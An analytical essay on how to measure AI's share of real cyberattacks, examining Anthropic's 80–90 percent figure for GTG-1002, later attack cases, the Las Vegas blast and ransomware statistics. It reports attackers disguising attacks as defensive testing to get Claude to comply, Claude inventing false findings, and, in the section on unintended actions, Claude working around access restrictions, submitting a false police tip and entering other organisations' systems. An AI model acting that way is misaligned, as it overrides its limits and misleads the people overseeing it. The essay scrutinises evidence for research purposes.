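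Claude therefore accounts for 86 to 99 percent of the clock time, and most likely 95 percent or more. This is higher than Anthropic's estimate, so the estimate probably isn't based on clock time. It can't be a simple count of requests either, because if Claude made 1,000 requests against one target and the operator made six decisions, Claude's share would be over 99 percent.

Counting the steps that Anthropic lists for the two sequences gives shares much closer to the figure of 80 to 90 percent. Anthropic lists 14 steps by Claude and two by the operator in the exploitation sequence, or 88 percent for Claude, and nine and two in the database sequence, or 82 percent.

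| Unit of counting | Claude's share |
|---|---|
| Requests, assuming 1,000 requests and six human decisions | 99% |
| Clock time in the two sequences | 86–99% |
| Listed steps, finding and exploiting a flaw | 88% |
| Listed steps, extracting a database | 82% |

Anthropic did not say that it counted this way, and the match may be a coincidence, but the method fits Graham's reference to campaign tasks. To get a result between 80 and 90 percent, it seems the unit has to be coarse enough that mapping a company's systems and approving an attack on them each count as one step.

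Clock time is a poor substitute for human-equivalent time. An agent may wait an hour for a scanner that a person would leave running, or write code in a minute that would take an expert a day. Suppose Claude spends three hours waiting for scans and one hour on an exploit, and the operator then spends ten minutes reviewing the result. The logged time would be four hours and ten minutes however long the same work would have taken a person. If a person could have started the scans in five minutes, the review makes up 1 percent of the human-equivalent time if the exploit would have taken that person 16 hours, and 22 percent if they could have adapted a public exploit in half an hour.

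The timings therefore aren't enough to calculate the time saved. That would also require an estimate of how long a competent team would take to do the same work, and in its announcement, Anthropic said only that a human team would have needed "vast amounts of time".

### What the count leaves out

The attackers built their own framework, including several servers that connected Claude to tools for browsing, code analysis, testing and running commands on other machines. Graham said they also maintained many accounts and a network that hid where their traffic came from. The timings include none of this work. If the attackers had spent 20 minutes on each of six approvals for all 30 targets, supervision would have taken 60 hours. If two programmers had worked full time for a month on the framework, they would have spent more than 300 hours on it. Nobody outside the group knows how long it took,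 or whether an AI helped to write it, but preparation could easily have been the larger part of the human work.

The choice of targets is missing too, except for the moment when an operator entered the target's name. A state-sponsored group has to decide which company or ministry holds something worth stealing, and that may involve analysts who never use the attack software.

It is less clear where checking results belongs in the count. Graham said that Claude's false claims forced the operators to spend more time on validation, but careful validation does not fit easily into 2 to 10 minutes. The operators may have done some of it outside Claude, for example by trying a password themselves, or they may have skipped it. False findings and failed attacks also inflate the AI's share of the count, because Claude still did the work behind them. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions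 among roughly 30 targets, so much of Claude's work may have gone into organisations that the group never got into.

Another gap is the work of the teams that apparently took over access after the first break-ins. It illustrates a general problem with estimates from one provider's logs. Everything Claude does is logged automatically, but human work is logged only when someone communicates with Claude, so the log overrepresents Claude's work relative to human work. Suppose the log covers 100 hours of human-equivalent work, of which Claude did 85. If the attackers did another 50 hours by hand elsewhere, Anthropic would see the same log, but the AI's share of the whole operation would fall from 85 to 57 percent. The log would also be the same if another company's model did those 50 hours, but the AI's share would then rise to 90 percent, while Claude's own share would fall to 57.

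For the same reason, the logs are weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", though the suggestion may well be true.

The logs probably contain more about the operators than Anthropic has published. Graham said that they kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. Anthropic used this pattern to help attribute the campaign. It could use the same timestamps to estimate how many hours the operators worked and how long Claude kept going while they were away. An agent that needs only a few approvals should be able to keep working during the operators' lunch breaks, so if Claude's activity regularly stopped when they left, they were supervising it more closely than the report suggests.

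### The dispute over the estimate

Security specialists began to question the account within days. Murray (2025) objected in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that the account contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records to see whether the same group has attacked them. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had not named any of the tools either, and quoted a security specialist known as djnn, who complained that little of the information could be verified.

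Anthropic's best answer came a month later, when Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers. This would help those partners but not the public. Anthropic has since changed its practice. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company's September 2026 account of later campaigns includes indicators.

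But indicators would not have confirmed the percentage, because they seldom show whether a person or a model carried out a given step. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity, which did publish indicators. Volexity was highly confident that a different group was using language models, because of the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, but stressed that no single item was conclusive. Such evidence can show that an AI took part, but it can hardly be used to measure how much the AI did. To check the 80 to 90 percent figure, an outside auditor would need Anthropic's counting rule and a sample of the session logs.

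Others doubted that the AI had added much to ordinary automation. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90 percent figure hard to accept and said existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details were plausible but probably overstated, and noted that state-backed groups have automated parts of their work for years. Anthropic itself had written that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that they used no fundamentally new techniques.

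This objection is stronger against counterfactual uplift than against the task share, because Claude may have performed nearly all the steps even if a script could have performed most of them. The best reply is that some steps are hard to script in advance, such as writing code for a flaw Claude had just found or judging which stolen records had intelligence value. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the novelty was an AI largely directing their sequence. Nobody has published a comparison that could settle the question by running the same framework against the same kind of target with conventional scripts in place of Claude.

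TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do what nobody else can. He asked why the models would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time. Anthropic's explanation is that the group disguised its attacks as defensive testing. He also treats the share of the work the AI did as a rate of compliance or success, but a model could fail at half of its tasks and still have performed 90 percent of the work.

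Murray suggested that Claude's false reports of success might explain why so few of the attacks worked. If "a handful" means three to five, the group got into 10 to 17 percent of its targets. That rate is poor only if such a group breaks into governments and large companies more often without AI, and Anthropic gave no figure for that. Attackers might also accept many failures if each attempt takes an operator an hour or two. An AI can do nearly all the work of an attack that fails, so a low success rate doesn't rule out a high task share.

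Mitrokotsa and Anthropic disagree less about the human labour than one would think from the headlines. Mitrokotsa described the operation as "a hybrid model" in which people supervised critical decisions and had to correct invented credentials. Anthropic also describes people approving the critical steps, and it calls the invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They differ mainly over whether "autonomous" is the right word for this arrangement. Measuring how much time the operators spent on corrections would do more to resolve this than further debate about the word.

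Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of using "dubious studies" to have open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does have interests at stake, and Graham used the campaign to argue for more government testing of models and for limits on chip exports to China. But the company also disclosed unflattering facts: the attackers deceived Claude, Claude invented results, and Anthropic took up to two weeks from the first confirmed offensive activity to detect the campaign. A possible motive is a good reason for an outside check of the figure, but it is not evidence that the figure is wrong.

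### Repetition without confirmation

No outside investigator appears to have published a count, and Anthropic does not appear to have revised its own. Other publications have repeated the estimate, with varying care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to "one AI developer" but applies it to the effort involved in an intrusion, which is broader than tactical work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, keeps both the word "estimated" and the limitation to tactical work. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, cites Anthropic for 80 to 90 percent of "the work" and gives the four to six decision points without Anthropic's "perhaps". All of these publications depend on the same unpublished analysis, so the repetition is not further evidence for the number.

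The figure is also no longer the upper end of what AI has done in real attacks. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world. In September, *BlueSTAR* cited a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents drove the intrusion from beginning to end.

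## Other incidents examined case by case

In September 2026, Anthropic described more hacking operations and judged AI's effect on them by speed, scale and depth, but didn't give an overall percentage like the one for GTG-1002. Speed is close to time saved. Scale is roughly the number of victims or the amount of stolen data, and depth seems to mean how far the attackers got into each victim's systems. None of the three has a fixed unit, so readers can check a judgement against the details of its case but can't easily rank one case against another. Anthropic also picked the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they are a poor guide to how much AI contributes to an ordinary attack.

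### Five cases from Anthropic's account

Four of the five cases below carry a label beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's term for actors who abuse AI.

| Case | What Anthropic reported | Measure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, data theft and extortion | Logins for over 40 companies in about 34 hours; AI agents did nearly all the work | Speed, scale and task share |
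| GTG-50029, hacktivism | One person, 42 targets, access to at least 14 | Scale |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Over 20 organisations targeted; AI workflows rebuilt detected malware | Scale and speed |
| GTG-15001, dating-app fraud | Three AI personas to each real person | Share of profiles |
| Avian influenza research | Thousands of messages over several weeks; mainly clerical help | Counterfactual uplift |

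GTG-50014 covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals company data and demands payment for not publishing it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and copied a store of login sessions, which held access tokens for more than 40 companies. The tokens apparently came from that one place, so they don't represent 40 separate break-ins, and a thief without AI who reached the store would have found them all. The theft's duration, 34 hours, is better evidence of what the AI added. But using it requires knowing how long the collective needed for a similar theft before it had agents, which Anthropic didn't report.

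The hacktivist, a French speaker, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. They broke into 14 of 42 targets, a success rate of 33 percent. That is higher than GTG-1002's rate, but many of the hacktivist's victims ran ordinary websites and were probably easier to break into. A better sign of the AI's contribution is the search engine that this one person built with it. The search engine combined stolen files with older leaks, tens of millions of rows in all, so that users could look up people linked to a political movement by name. Anthropic didn't publish a figure for the time saved, but a software firm could produce one by estimating how many months such a platform would normally take to build.

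GTG-20006 automated much more of its routine work. Its operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions that drove the AI workflows. Anthropic concluded that the group had become faster, and that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections sooner than defenders can develop them. Anthropic gave no measured speed-up, which would require comparing how long a rebuild takes with and without AI.

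In the dating-app case, a studio in China ran more than 20 apps that promised human company and filled them mostly with Claude-powered personas. These personas outnumbered real profiles three to one, but the AI's share of the writing may have been higher, because another model drafted replies for the paid workers behind the real profiles. Claude's personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If a paid writer needed a minute for each, that would be about 39,000 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for nearly 500 people. The studio would probably never have hired that many writers, so most of those hours are added scale rather than saved labour. Counting profiles also understates the role of the real people, who made the live video calls that reassured suspicious users. Claude could not make those calls.

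The influenza researcher, who worked outside the US, used Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic did not assert that the researcher intended harm. Its safeguards blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and "primarily clerical", and it counted help with data analysis and study design as clerical, though designing a study is not usually considered clerical work. The judgement makes more sense if it means that a working scientist, probably with access to virus samples, could have done much the same without these models. Anthropic supported it partly with what it already knew about the models' abilities in biology, and not only with the logs.

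Another case in the same account shows that the measures can give very different results in biology. A customer of an illicit reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The AI did nearly all the drafting in about an hour, while a scientist might have needed weeks. But the laboratory work was still to come, and the finished application doesn't show that the AI made any of that work easier.

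### "Many skilled operators"

Anthropic's most ambitious claim in this account concerns the hacktivist, the financially motivated criminals and the Russian espionage operator. It wrote that each ran a campaign against several victims that a year earlier "would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeated this without adding evidence. Anthropic's statement combines a claim about labour (the campaigns needed many people) with one about ability (those people needed knowledge that the attackers lacked), and the evidence for the two differs.

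The labour saving from AI is probably real but smaller than the raw volumes of stolen data suggest. Anthropic cited breaches completed in two to three hours, individuals who handled dozens of victims in parallel, and more stolen data than one person could process "manually". But criminals already used automation before language models, so the relevant comparison is one person with good scripts. One ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, searched 1.8 million phone apps for exposed credentials using ten rented servers and an existing scanning tool, which takes a lot of computing but fairly little labour, with or without an AI.

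The best support for the claim about ability is Anthropic's observation that the ShinyHunters operators often did not seem to understand the systems they had entered. They set a general goal and left the specifics to the AI. Operators like these would normally need a colleague who could navigate the victim's network. The same argument fails for GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links this actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group that was breaking into government networks long before AI agents existed. A state service already has skilled operators, so AI may have saved this group labour without making anything newly possible.

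The comparison with "a year ago" is also a problem, because GTG-1002 was already running Claude as an agent against about 30 organisations a year before the account appeared. Taken literally, the sentence compares today's AI with AI that was already good enough for a campaign of that size. Anthropic presumably meant a comparison with attackers who had no AI agents, but then "a year ago" is the wrong baseline.

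Investigators could test the claim by comparing the ShinyHunters collective before and after it adopted agents, since police files on its earlier thefts might show how many people took part and for how long. They could also ask penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, to estimate how many hours a sample of the logged tasks would take, without telling them that an AI had performed the tasks. A more expensive test would give one skilled person, with scripts but no language model, a copy of a victim's network and the same 34 hours.

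Banning attackers' accounts is a poor test of how much an AI system contributed, because an attacker can return under a new name or switch to another service. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and the platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The aftermath of a ban therefore shows, at best, how much more Claude helps than the next available model.

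### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic warned readers not to infer an attack's severity from the AI's independence, because "autonomy and harm are separate axes". Several of the most serious compromises it described came from operations in which a human directed every step. It did not list them, but it said GTG-20006's operators made each targeting decision themselves, at least when Claude was running commands on victims' networks. That group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. By contrast, GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, had thirteen AI agents collecting publicly accessible documents on a schedule with no human involved.

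A simple formula explains why the two can diverge:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Expected harm is the number of attempts times the success rate times the damage per success, so it does not measure how much of the work the AI did. Suppose an unattended agent attempts 1,000 attacks on small businesses, succeeds in 2 percent of them and causes $5,000 of damage with each success. The expected harm is $100,000. If a person instead directs an AI step by step through one attack on a hospital, with a 50 percent chance of causing $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $5 million. That is fifty times as much, although the AI acted far less independently.

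Autonomy can still increase harm by allowing more attempts. Anthropic argued that autonomy reduces the labour and skill needed for each campaign, so targets that were not worth an attacker's time become worthwhile. In the example, the agent would need 50,000 attempts to match the attack on the hospital. That is far too many for a human crew, but software could perhaps make them if enough weak targets remain.

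### What attackers' own servers reveal

Outside investigators occasionally have a better record than the AI provider. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity firm, recovered the attacker's files, which cover both companies' models. Neither company's own logs could do that. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), a single operator wrote 1,088 prompts, which led the AI to execute 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. Live Science reported that Gambit's representatives attributed about 75 percent of the remote hacking activity to Claude.

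The 75 percent figure is a task share, and it is better documented than the 80 to 90 percent for GTG-1002 because it comes with counts of prompts and commands. There was about one prompt for every five commands, and sessions averaged 32 prompts, so the operator seems to have been in steady conversation with the AI. A share of 75 percent is therefore compatible with a person steering throughout.

The percentage probably also leaves out some of the AI's work. While Claude worked inside the networks, the operator ran the stolen data through GPT-4.1 and used the analysis to give Claude new tasks. If "remote hacking activity" means commands run on the victims' machines, the percentage excludes both this analysis and the time the operator spent reading it.

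The evidence from the victims is weaker. Gambit named the federal tax authority and the national electoral institute among the victims, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), but Mexican authorities denied the breach. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, still lists the case as actual harm. That listing adds little evidence, because the explanation in OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) is AI-generated and relies on the published report and expert analysis. Dragos, an industrial security firm, is a more useful second source. It helped Gambit investigate the intrusion into Monterrey's water utility and examined over 350 of the recovered files, most of them scripts written by AI.

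Dragos' *AI in the Breach* separates the three kinds of gain fairly well. It reports no new techniques. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the network, but built it from publicly available methods. Dragos judged that the AI cut the time needed to build such tools from days or weeks to hours. If "days or weeks" means 40 to 120 hours of work and "hours" means four to eight, this part of the work was 5 to 30 times faster. The range is wide because Dragos was comparing the case with its general experience and had no second team to time.

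Dragos also found evidence that Claude made the attacker more capable at one step. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. Claude identified one server as a gateway to the systems that monitor and control the water supply, and suggested it as a target. Without the AI, this attacker might well have overlooked the server. But the attempt to get through the gateway failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. Claude's help didn't change the outcome because the next step was still too unlikely to succeed.

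Amazon's security team also found another attacker's plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that used at least two commercial AI services and got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon rated the campaign as broad in scale but shallow in depth. Its evidence on depth is unusually good, because the attacker's own notes record repeated failures against targets that were patched or well protected. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt them when conditions differed from the plan, and moved on to easier victims.

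AWS made a counterfactual claim much like Anthropic's, that such a scale would previously have required "a significantly larger and more skilled team". The 600 compromised firewalls are weak support for this claim, because the attacker got in through weak passwords and ordinary scripts have long been able to try passwords on thousands of devices. The amount and variety of custom software on the server is stronger support, since AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. AWS inferred that an AI had written the software partly from its style, such as comments that only repeat the name of a function. Some human beginners write like that too, but the AI-generated attack plans on the same server make the inference fairly safe.

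Both cases became known because investigators obtained material from the attackers' servers. Check Point Research noted that every operation in its digest had been exposed by an attacker's mistake or an AI provider's monitoring, rather than by the victims' own defences. Outside investigators therefore learn most about careless attackers. These reports typically describe a modestly skilled person with a great deal of AI help, which may partly be because such attackers are more likely to be caught.

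The same digest covers Bissa Scanner, a mass-hacking platform with more than 900 confirmed victims. Its operator used Claude to read the scanner's code, fix problems and decide which victims to focus on, while the scanner itself broke into victims' systems. An analyst who counted only the commands sent to victims would put the AI's share near zero. But if the operator could not have kept the scanner running without AI help, the AI was necessary for many of the compromises. The published evidence doesn't show whether the operator needed that help.

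Check Point Research concluded that the techniques in all these cases were old, and that AI had changed their speed, their scale and the breadth of knowledge available to one operator. This agrees with the conclusions of Anthropic, Amazon and Dragos. The finding that the techniques were old is fairly secure, because investigators can compare them with public catalogues. How much AI changed the speed and scale is a matter of professional judgement in every case.

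### The Las Vegas explosion

When an attacker only asks a chatbot questions, the AI's task share is close to zero, and the whole dispute is about the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the AI. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said there was "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. McMahill called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device" (The Star, *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say*, 2025).

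The searches police described are less specific than that. According to Fortune (2025), Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. These questions are consistent with planning an attack, but only some relate to building a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already publicly available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

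OpenAI's reply is relevant, but it doesn't establish that the AI made no difference. Information can be public and still hard to find, understand or put together, and a chatbot may save a person hours or keep them from giving up. How much that help matters depends on the person. Livelsberger was a Green Beret, a member of the Army's special forces, who had deployed twice to Afghanistan. He probably knew more about weapons than most people who might ask the same questions, and could probably have answered them with an ordinary search engine. ChatGPT most likely saved him a little time. To say more, investigators would need to compare his chat history with his web searches and the device, and establish which answers he used.

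### Unintended actions on real websites

Claude has also acted on real systems without any attacker involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude, among other things, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and worked around restrictions on data access. In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence". Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

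On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form as if it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They replied that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to the police.

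The AI's task share here was practically 100 percent, since people had only set up the exercise. Time saved has no meaning, because nobody wanted the tip and no person would otherwise have written it. Counterfactual uplift doesn't fit well either, as there was no threat actor whose abilities could increase. Still, there would have been no false tip without the AI. The tip did very little damage, largely because of the site's spam filter. If it had reached a detective, Claude's part would have been the same, but the police might have spent days on a false lead.

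Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe than the four examined earlier in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those four, Claude had been told that its hacking tests were simulations, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude carried out the actions itself in both sets of cases, so its share of the task would not distinguish a false tip in a spam folder from a break-in.

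## Statistics across many accounts and attacks

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, to see what attackers do beyond the most notable cases.

Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts, and the study covers only those with enough detail to analyse. For each account, the team wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the techniques it described and matched them to ATT&CK entries. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK.

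That is 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. The team therefore seems to have counted each technique about once per account, however often the attacker used it. The data also leaves out everything the attackers did without Claude, so nobody can calculate a task share from this data.

Such statistics are more useful for seeing at which stages attackers turn to AI. Users of 560 accounts (67 percent) had Claude help develop malware, but users of only 54 (6.5 percent) had it help with lateral movement. Most of these attackers apparently used Claude to prepare, then either worked inside the victim's network without it or never got in.

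Verizon, a US telecommunications company that publishes a yearly report on data breaches (the DBIR), used 11 months of this data, covering 793 attackers. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that the median technique already had 55 known examples in malicious software, and that fewer than 2.5 percent of observations involved a technique with one example or none. Verizon concluded that attackers mainly use AI to automate and scale methods that defenders already know how to detect. It also warned that this conclusion might be out of date (CGTN, 2026). Its data don't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Measuring how rare a technique is can also miss real novelty, because an exploit for a previously unknown flaw still falls under a technique that intruders have used for decades.

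### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which combines three signals:

score = actor's threat profile + model's contribution + observed or potential impact

Traditional risk equations multiply instead:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Multiplication suits a forecast, because an attack fails if any necessary ingredient is missing. But the product is zero if any factor is zero, and the team wanted to flag some of those cases for defenders. In one example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. A multiplied score would be zero because the user has no harmful intent. In another example, an attacker has built working malware but has no known victim yet.

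The disadvantage of adding the signals is that very different cases can get the same score. If each signal runs from 0 to 10 and has equal weight, an attacker with 9 for profile, 9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact gets 18, and so does an attacker with 6 for each. Multiplying would give the first attacker 0 and the second 216. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

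A less obvious problem is that only one of the three signals concerns the AI. An experienced spy who breaks into a ministry with trivial help from Claude still scores highly on the other two signals, profile and impact. The team uses the score to discuss which attackers get the most "uplift", but the score doesn't compare each attacker with the same attacker working without AI. Publishing the model's contribution as a separate number would at least show how much of each score reflects Claude's help.

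### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Nearly all of this increase was a shift from low to medium. In Verizon's version of the data, fewer than 1 percent of the 793 attackers, so at most seven, were rated high or critical. If many accounts were just below the cut-off for medium, a rise of a few points in the average score would have been enough to produce the shift.

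The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, while account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose 8.9 percent and phishing fell 8.6 percent. Attackers may have let Claude do more of the work within each technique, which the counts would not show, or they may have chosen more serious targets. Anthropic may also have become better at finding serious cases, and Guru and colleagues accept that this may have contributed.

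Better detection of medium-risk attackers could, in principle, explain the whole rise. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 medium-risk attackers use Claude in each half-year. At first Anthropic catches 20 percent of each group, so it bans 200 low-risk and 100 medium-risk accounts, and 33 percent of the banned accounts are medium risk. Later it catches 50 percent of the medium-risk attackers but still 20 percent of the low-risk ones. It then bans 200 low-risk and 250 medium-risk accounts, and the medium-risk share is 56 percent even though the attackers haven't changed. The detection rate for medium-risk attackers would have to rise by a factor of 2.5 relative to the rate for low-risk attackers, which seems a lot for six months, so part of the rise is probably real.

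Anthropic could check this by running one fixed version of its detectors over the logs from both periods. The problem will get worse in any repeat of the study, because the company has since updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk attackers and will find more of them even if their number stays the same. The rising share also can't establish the study's other conclusion, that more attackers are using AI, because a percentage within a selected sample doesn't measure how many attackers use AI overall.

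### What technique counts miss

The number of techniques an attacker used correlates only weakly with its risk score in this sample, although analysts have often taken a wide range of techniques as a sign of a capable attacker. The correlation is r = 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so technique counts account for about 7 percent of the variation in scores (r² = 0.07). GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk attackers used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that counting techniques is a poor way to judge risk, and that GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffolding let Claude chain the stages of an attack together.

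This inference is partly circular. Anthropic designed the score and had already investigated GTG-1002, so it is unsurprising that a case it considered exceptional scored highest. A weak correlation could equally mean that technique counts are uninformative or that the score is. The result for lateral movement has a similar weakness. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, but the team says lateral movement carries one of the highest risk weights in its scoring, so the weighting may explain part of the gap.

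The team checked for one kind of circularity by removing technical sophistication from the score. The top six attackers stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96). The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on that component, but the remaining components could still be poor measures of danger. A better test would compare both the score and the technique count with something outside the score, such as the number of break-ins that victims confirmed. Analysts at another company could also rate the activity summaries without seeing Anthropic's scores.

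One good argument against counting techniques doesn't depend on the score. Claude can supply techniques that an attacker has never learned, so a long list is no longer much evidence of skill. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic also assigned these skill ratings, but we would expect such a small difference if the AI makes up for the skills an attacker lacks. A list of techniques also leaves out who linked the steps together, and in June 2026 ATT&CK had no entry for an agent that directs an attack from one stage to the next.

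### Where the 84 percent came from

Every account in Anthropic's sample used AI, so the study can't show how common AI is in attacks generally. Several widely reported percentages appear to measure this. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covered a survey about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The headline gives the 84 percent as a share of attacks, but the first sentence gives it as a share of surveyed victims.

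The figure comes from a survey by Semperis, a security company, of 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*). Of these organisations, 69 percent had suffered several within a year, so the share of victims that had an attack involving AI can differ from the share of attacks that involved it. For example, if 69 of 100 victims had two attacks each and 31 had one, there were 169 attacks. If 84 of the victims each had one attack that involved AI, only about 50 percent of the attacks involved it.

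"Involved" is also a very broad category here. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* describes the 84 percent as attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40 percent of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and that 44 percent said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI agents or systems. These two figures add up to 84. If Semperis added them to get its total, more than half of it consists of attacks on the victims' AI, and the attackers may have used none of their own. The 40 percent is probably the better estimate of how often victims believed that attackers had used AI as a tool.

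But victims are poorly placed to know whether an attacker used AI. A polished phishing email may come from a chatbot or from a person who writes well, and login records seldom show which. The survey's respondents may also be untypical. Of them, 59 percent said that their organisation had paid the ransom, whereas jcmunera reports from Verizon's data that 69 percent of victims did not pay. Wrong guesses about AI can't explain this difference, so the two sources must cover different kinds of victims or define payment differently.

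### The withdrawn 80 percent

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83 percent of ransomware attacks, or 2,272 of 2,811, to "AI-enabled" gangs. It is a working paper by two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The paper reached 2,272 by labeling eight gangs AI-enabled and counting every attack by them.

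The total is just as doubtful. The paper gives 2,811 as the number of recorded ransomware attacks, but elsewhere it lists the same number for ten gangs in 2024.

| Gangs | Attacks in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Eight "AI-enabled" gangs, including LockBit, RansomHub and Akira | 2,272 |
| Play | 340 |
| Medusa | 199 |
| All ten | 2,811 |

The 80.83 percent therefore appears to be eight gangs' share of the attacks carried out by ten. All ten are listed under the heading "AI associated" in the paper, and counting them all would have made the figure 100 percent. Many other gangs were active that year. The incident response firm S-RM alone dealt with 58 ransomware groups in 2024 and 67 in 2025, according to DLA Piper (2026).

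The evidence for the labels was thin too. For Akira, which carried out 314 attacks in 2024, the paper cites an article whose headline describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about the following year. The research it cites for FunkSec does concern the gang's own use of AI, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks, or 2.6 percent.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense with no proof. According to Techzine, other critics complained that the paper cited malware projects inactive for years and that nobody could tell how the researchers had established AI's involvement. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, but the number had already spread. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) had said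 that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence", a natural reading given that the paper's subtitle called them "AI-Driven".

A figure from the security firm CrowdStrike may have a similar weakness. The firm reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89 percent in 2025 (News Times, 2026). If CrowdStrike counted every attack by these groups, the figure includes attacks in which they used no AI.

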